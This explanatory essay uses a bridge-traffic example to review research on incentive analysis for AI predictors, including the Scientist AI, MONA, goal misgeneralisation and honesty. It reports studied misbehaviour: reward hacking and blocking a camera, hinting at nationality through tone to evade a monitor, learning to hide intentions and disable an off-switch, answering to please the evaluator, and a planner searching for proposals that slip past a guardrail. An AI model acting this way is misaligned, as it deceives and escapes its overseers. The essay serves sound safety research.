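The consequences of a predictor's answers can also return through later datasets. If the city publishes forecasts for a year and then trains a new forecaster on the longer log, the log will include traffic that the old forecasts helped to cause. Bengio and colleagues allow this as long as the new records enter as ordinary evidence. The new forecaster can learn from them how drivers react, but it isn't rewarded for what its predecessor caused. However, a city that kept developing whichever of two forecasters had the better live record would be rewarding steering again, even if each training run followed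 the rules. The design forbids this kind of selection, but an organisation would find it hard to ignore how well its own products had worked.

A goal-seeking process, which researchers call an *inner optimiser*, could still form inside the network by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training starts from a random network, which is too disorganised to have goals, and moves towards a posterior that has none, so the risk lies between these two points. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful inner optimiser would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, which the loss penalises and which is rare according to the bound. The Explainer's written reasoning might also reveal an inner optimiser, though they concede that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

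The penalty could be very small, however. Suppose safety questions make up 5% of training, and a harmful plan requires false answers to one in 10,000 of them. Even at the maximum Brier penalty of 1 per false answer, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have a minimum weight in training, which helps, but the reply still depends mostly on C_bad and R_shell.

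Finally, the Scaffold may itself be an agent. It can call on an untrusted planner and check the planner's proposals with the predictor. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a program that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the deployment code compares these estimates with fixed limits.

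A planner that searches hard could find proposals that the predictor misjudges, as with the €90 toll. If the Guardrail wrongly passed one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors were independent, a planner that submitted 10,000 such plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The safety bound does not cover such adversarial questions. Lu and Bengio recommend using other controls alongside the predictor, including restricted permissions, independent verification, and monitoring that the agent cannot detect.

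### Evidence so far

LawZero's July release proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions but reports no results from a trained predictor. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, which found that existing language models can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. The finding is relevant to whether models can recognise that they are in training, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

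An outside experiment, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), comes closer by testing whether seven leading language models already have the consistency that the Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. Each model estimated a probability directly and, in separate conversations, estimated the probabilities needed to calculate it. In the toll example, a model would be inconsistent if it put the chance of a jam at 50% but its other answers implied 44%.

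GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps of 0.26 and 0.37 in log-odds, or about 6.5 and 9 points for a probability near 50%. The gaps were largest when a model had to combine several claims described only in words. Every model did well on questions about interventions, but the answers could be worked out from a table of counts supplied with the questions, and it is much harder to predict how drivers would react to an unpublished forecast.

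Answers with large gaps also had larger errors, averaging 2.2 to 4.8 times those of answers with small gaps, depending on the model. A Guardrail could treat a large gap as a warning sign, since measuring the gap doesn't require knowing the truth. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its average gap. Consistency is also no evidence of disinterest, because none of the seven models had consequence-invariant training.

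According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

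## What can go wrong even when the diagram shows no incentive?

A forecaster that the city trains on an old log and then freezes has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the traffic, because no path in the diagram leads from the traffic to its loss. This result assumes that the diagram is accurate and that the forecaster minimises its loss perfectly. The real bridge may have connections that nobody drew, and the trained network may have learned to do something else. Even if both assumptions hold, the forecaster can still make traffic worse or give answers that its own information contradicts.

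### A missing arrow

Suppose the city freezes the forecaster's parameters but leaves one setting adjustable, which shifts every forecast up or down. An unexpected jam brings ten complaints, a false alarm brings one, and a correct forecast brings none. Each month an operator tries a new setting and keeps it if complaints fall. On a morning with a 20% chance of a jam, announcing a clear road leads to two complaints on average, and announcing a jam leads to 0.8. The operator's choices will therefore push the forecasts upwards. If C stands for complaints and Z for the setting, the missing path is

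F₁ → C₁ → Z₂ → F₂.

An auditor who read only the training code would not find it, because complaints never enter that code.

Carey accepts that analysts sometimes know too little about the causal structure to apply the tests, and that some situations don't fit a fixed graph. The bridge operator observes the system and responds strategically, and Carey adds that when people do this, policies can influence one another through channels that the original graph does not show.

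An analyst can also draw the arrows correctly but choose the wrong decision-maker, as with the actor-critic pair. Carey finds the same problem in a single Q-learning program. The program has an ICI on its future surroundings, but this ICI disappears if the analyst treats the decision-maker as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

The best response is to look for missing arrows by experiment. The city could list everyone who can change the forecaster, invent a batch of complaints, and check whether next month's forecasts change. This rules out only the channels somebody thought to test. But the theory narrows the search, since a missing arrow creates an ICI only if it completes a path from the forecast to whatever the city uses to score or select forecasters.

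### A learned goal that differs from the objective

Incentive analysis describes the policy that scores best on the stated objective. But training produces a network that scored well on particular records, and more than one goal may fit those records.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system performs optimally in training but, in new situations, competently pursues a different objective and does very badly by the intended one. The paper proves that if training could produce any system that is optimal on an ambiguous set of situations, it could produce one that misgeneralises, provided the two objectives diverge enough elsewhere.

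Suppose the evidence on every evening in the bridge log pointed strongly to either a jam or a clear road the next morning. One forecaster always gives its best estimate. Another does so when the evidence is strong, but announces a clear road whenever the evidence is doubtful. Both have the same loss on the log and the same diagram. Then a new housing estate makes the evidence doubtful on many evenings, and the second forecaster announces a clear road for mornings when a jam is as likely as not.

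A trained model can be far from the optimum of its reward, as an accident in the *MONA* experiments shows. In the loan task, a monitor was meant to penalise the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality in its summary. Farquhar and colleagues once flipped the sign by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning it. Under ordinary training, the model still didn't mention nationality and kept hinting at it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so it rarely tried the openly rewarded behaviour. They also warn that their method removes an incentive from the training but doesn't guarantee how the model behaves, since a model may have acquired a "character" that pursues the same hacks anyway.

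The city can add doubtful evenings to the training records, which would separate the two forecasters. That fixes this ambiguity but not the ones nobody has noticed. Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful goals would require many coordinated errors, but their argument depends on quantities nobody has measured.

### An incentive of unknown strength

The result of the graphical test does not change when a designer weakens a path without removing it, for example by having the city publish its forecast at short notice.

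Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is actually present when the arrows permit one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known d-separation result that variables with an open path between them are almost always dependent. The bridge example fits this suggestion, since under weak influence the ICI on the traffic vanished only because the self-consistent forecast was exactly 50%. If the ICI almost never vanishes, the important question is how large it is.

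The size of an ICI can be difficult to measure. Carey points out that an ICI is defined using a *cross-world* quantity, which combines two situations that cannot both happen, and that such quantities are sometimes impossible to estimate even in principle. The bridge is an easy case because the city can publish one number and send the scorer a different one, but most systems don't allow a similar intervention.

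A designer also needs to know how much data the training uses. In an earlier example, steering saved about 0.0001 per morning, and the city would need millions of mornings to detect a saving that small. A company that trained one forecaster on 10,000 bridges would collect 3.65 million mornings of data in a year. Its training could therefore pick up an incentive that is negligible for a single city.

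### Harm from an accurate forecast

Suppose the city has always sent traffic marshals to the bridge. A frozen forecaster, trained on those mornings, gives a 90% chance of a clear road on dry mornings and 60% on wet ones. Half of all mornings are wet. Marshals help most on wet mornings, but the city assumes they do little good then and, to save money, now sends them only when the forecast is above 75%.

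| | Clear roads, dry mornings | Clear roads, wet mornings | Clear roads overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals every morning | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Marshals only when the forecast is above 75% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.81 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well forecasts separate good outcomes from bad ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen clear morning had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen jammed one, with ties counting half. The forecaster's AUC is higher after deployment because the city has made the wet mornings worse, even though the forecaster had no incentive to cause this.

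The example is based on a medical one in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). A hypothetical hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate.

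The paper studies a setting with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient feature and a previous policy of treating either everyone or nobody. If the treatment never hurts and doctors give it to the patients with the best prospects, the AUC never falls after deployment, however accurate the model was on the old records. When the old policy was to treat everyone, the new one harms any patients who lose a treatment that would have helped them.

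A calibration check would reveal a change at the bridge, because the forecaster still gives a 60% chance of a clear road on wet mornings, when only 30% are now clear. But the check would also raise an alarm if the city had sent marshals on wet mornings for the first time and they had cleared the road. In their setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because the outcomes have not changed. The city should count jams under the old and new rules, preferably in a randomised trial. Forecasting the outcome of each action, sending marshals or not, would have prevented the mistake.

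A system can also still influence people after a redesign removes its incentive to do so. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that matches new players with opponents who own expensive items, to make the new players want to buy them. The designer then changes the score to count the purchases players would make if their opinions of the items had stayed the same. But the matches also teach players about the game, and the effect of that learning on purchases still counts toward the score. If knowledge and opinions change together, choosing matches for what they teach may change opinions too. The people who proposed the method conceded this in a reply to the post.

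Removing the incentive still helps in some cases. In another comment, Holtman considers a site that suggests five posts in a row, where each visitor leaves at the first one they don't click. Visitors click each cat post with probability 50%. They click a first panda post with probability 40%, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks all the rest. Showing pandas brings an average of 2 clicks per visitor, and showing cats brings about 0.97. If the system is scored as though opinions stayed fixed, pandas count for only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, no choice of score would prevent the system from influencing them.

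Carey's *impact incentive* test catches such side effects. It flags any variable downstream of the decision, as long as some utility is downstream too, so it flags the traffic in the frozen forecaster's diagram, where the ICI test flags nothing. One response is to penalise the system for moving the variable away from a baseline. Carey points out that this creates an ICI on the variable, because the system now gains by holding it in place. That may suit a city that wants to protect drivers' habits from every source of change, but it gives the forecaster a new incentive to influence drivers.

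### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues proved that the tests in *Agent Incentives* are complete, but those tests cover only a single decision. For agents that make several decisions, theorists know most about value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the first test proved complete for that case.

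Like the minimal reduction for a single decision, the test removes the information links from nonrequisite observations. With several decisions, removing one link can make another nonrequisite, so the analyst repeats the step until none remain. The order of removal makes no difference. The link from a chance variable survives exactly when that observation has positive value in some model with the same arrows.

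The theorem requires the diagram to be *soluble*, meaning that the agent can always choose the best rule for a decision without knowing the rules behind its earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition. Suppose instead that one program sets the bridge's tolls in two shifts. The evening shift sees the weather report, and the morning shift sees only the evening toll. The evening shift could charge €2.01 instead of €2.00 to signal rain. The morning shift can use this signal only if it knows the evening shift's rule, so the diagram is not soluble. The *MONA* loan task has the same structure, with the tone of the summary as the signal.

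The theorem also does not cover an agent's memories of its own past decisions. If the first decision has one best choice, the agent can always make that choice, so it never needs to look up what it chose. For insoluble diagrams, Carey's thesis extends the results to a further class, but a complete test remains an open problem. It is hard to prove that the direct link to a later decision ever matters, because information can also reach that decision mixed into several other decisions.

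Whether an ICI exists at one decision can depend on the agent's policy at its other decisions. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9-9. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an ICI. If it sets the first digit to 8, the second digit makes no difference. He therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under every policy, under some policy, under every optimal policy and under some optimal policy.

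The single-decision test can still rule out all four kinds of incentive for an agent with many decisions. The analyst treats all but one of the decisions as chance variables. If no path runs from the remaining decision through the variable in question to a utility, none of the four exists. A finding that an incentive is possible is less conclusive.

### Carey's assessment

Carey considers causal models of incentives successful for organising AI safety problems. For example, research on path-specific objectives used them to show that several separately invented proposals work the same way. He considers the models only partly successful for designing real systems, and notes that few researchers have tried them in practical experiments.

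Carey thinks one problem is that designers rarely have the causal knowledge the methods need. To stop a recommender from manipulating people, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how preferences change without manipulation. Most leading systems contain no explicit causal model, and the data are expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust system must have learned a causal model, but Carey replies that real systems are not that robust and that any causal model they have learned is spread over a huge number of parameters.

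Carey's other main criticism is that safety often depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, which arrows do not show. For example, in his own work on shutting systems down, a system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer on average if three conditions hold: the system stops when told to, stopping does no harm, and the overseer gives the order whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. The arrows in a diagram cannot show whether a bridge official would notice in time to give that order. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

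### Why an incentive-free predictor may not be honest

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the value the system considers most likely. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful.

Their diagram is easy to apply to the bridge. Let Y be whether the bridge jammed, N the measurements that the system receives, and D its answer to the question "Did the bridge jam?" An official watches a camera and records a verdict, E. The utility U is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. With K for the camera picture, the main arrows are

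Y → N → D → U

Y → K → E → U.

There is no direct arrow from Y to U because the official cannot see Y and so cannot use it to reward answers. In the paper's terms, Y is *latent* for the evaluator.

The answer D affects nothing except U, so the diagram admits no ICI on the traffic, the camera or the official. The system may still learn to be dishonest. Suppose that on foggy mornings the bridge jams 80% of the time, but the official sees a jam only 30% of the time. A system that maximises its reward answers "clear", because that matches the official's verdict on 70% of those mornings, although its own information makes a jam far more likely. A Brier score doesn't help, because if the city scored forecasts against the official's verdicts, the best forecast of a jam would be 30% rather than 80%.

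The paper calls a system an *evaluation simulator* if it predicts the evaluation instead of the fact. It proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every *robustly capable* system is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable system is one that acts optimally under any change to its environment. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If an official is wrong on 10% of mornings and the system can't predict which ones, the honest answer is still the most likely to match the official's evaluation.

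The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. If the training records contain no fog, for example, the official is always right, so reporting the jam and reporting what the official will say earn the same reward every time. If the official would be wrong in some situation outside training, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce the evaluation simulator, which reports what the official will say. The proof applies the earlier result about ambiguous goals to these two goals.

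This impossibility result shows that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee honesty, but not how likely dishonesty is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions ask only for the values of those variables, and that the evaluator makes the best possible use of what it can see. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. If a question refers to something with no counterpart in the system's model, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes a single decision that affects only the utility.

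The theorem leaves several ways out:

- Developers could find a training strategy that favours honest systems over equally capable evaluation simulators.
- They could base feedback on the system's internal workings as well as its answers, if interpretability methods become good enough.
- They could make a latent variable observable, as the astronomer Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune, whose position others had inferred from the orbit of Uranus. A pressure sensor under the road would do the same for jams, but some questions will always lack such an instrument.

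Friedl and colleagues do not offer a worked-out solution. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The Scientist AI separates facts from claims, which might favour honest answers, but Bengio and colleagues have to assume that factual statements keep their intended meaning inside the predictor.

### Tests on trained systems

Very few experiments have tested these diagrams' predictions on trained systems. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* describes an early one, on how learning algorithms respond when people can interrupt them. The diagrams predicted that methods that keep whichever policy scores best would learn to hide their intentions and disable an off-switch. Q-learning would do neither, and one version of a related algorithm, SARSA, would disable the switch without hiding its intentions. Tests in small simulated worlds matched these predictions.

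The main recent test is *MONA*. According to its diagram, short-sighted training should remove the incentive to set up later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues compared *MONA* with ordinary training, using the same rewards and changing only how far back the training credited them. In the loan data, an applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. After training, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the *MONA* model's barely changed. This is good evidence because it shows that nationality caused the ordinarily trained model's decisions. In the programming task, the researchers also confirmed that models trained with either method had tried the hack, so the *MONA* models' results weren't just due to a failure to discover it.

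In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the camera-blocking task. The original project's released results, which are not an independent replication, show hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under *MONA*. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has learned so little may also be unable to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned overseers prevent it.

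*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a causal influence diagram of their task, consult it before acting, and revise it as they go. The paper uses the diagrams as a safety tool and doesn't test whether the diagrams predict incentives correctly.

All of these experiments concern systems that act. A good test of a predictor could use a simulated bridge where jams occur on 70% of mornings without a forecast, and publishing p makes the probability 0.5 + a(p − 0.5). Researchers could write down the predictions before training:

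| Training method | Strength a | Predicted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error on published forecasts | 0.8 | 0% or 100% |
| Trial and error on published forecasts | 0.3 | 50% |
| Small gradient updates with a stop-gradient | 0.8 | 50% |
| Trial and error, scoring only hidden forecasts | any | 70% |

The researchers would need to show that each forecaster was accurate about events it could not affect, so that nobody mistook a weak forecaster for a safe one. They could then show drivers one number and send the scorer another, to measure how much of the score came from the forecast's effect on traffic. On mornings when a camera was blocked but the researchers knew the real traffic conditions, they could test whether the forecaster reported jams or camera readings. One team could also secretly add a channel, such as an operator who responds to complaints, and see whether a second team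 included it when drawing the diagram.
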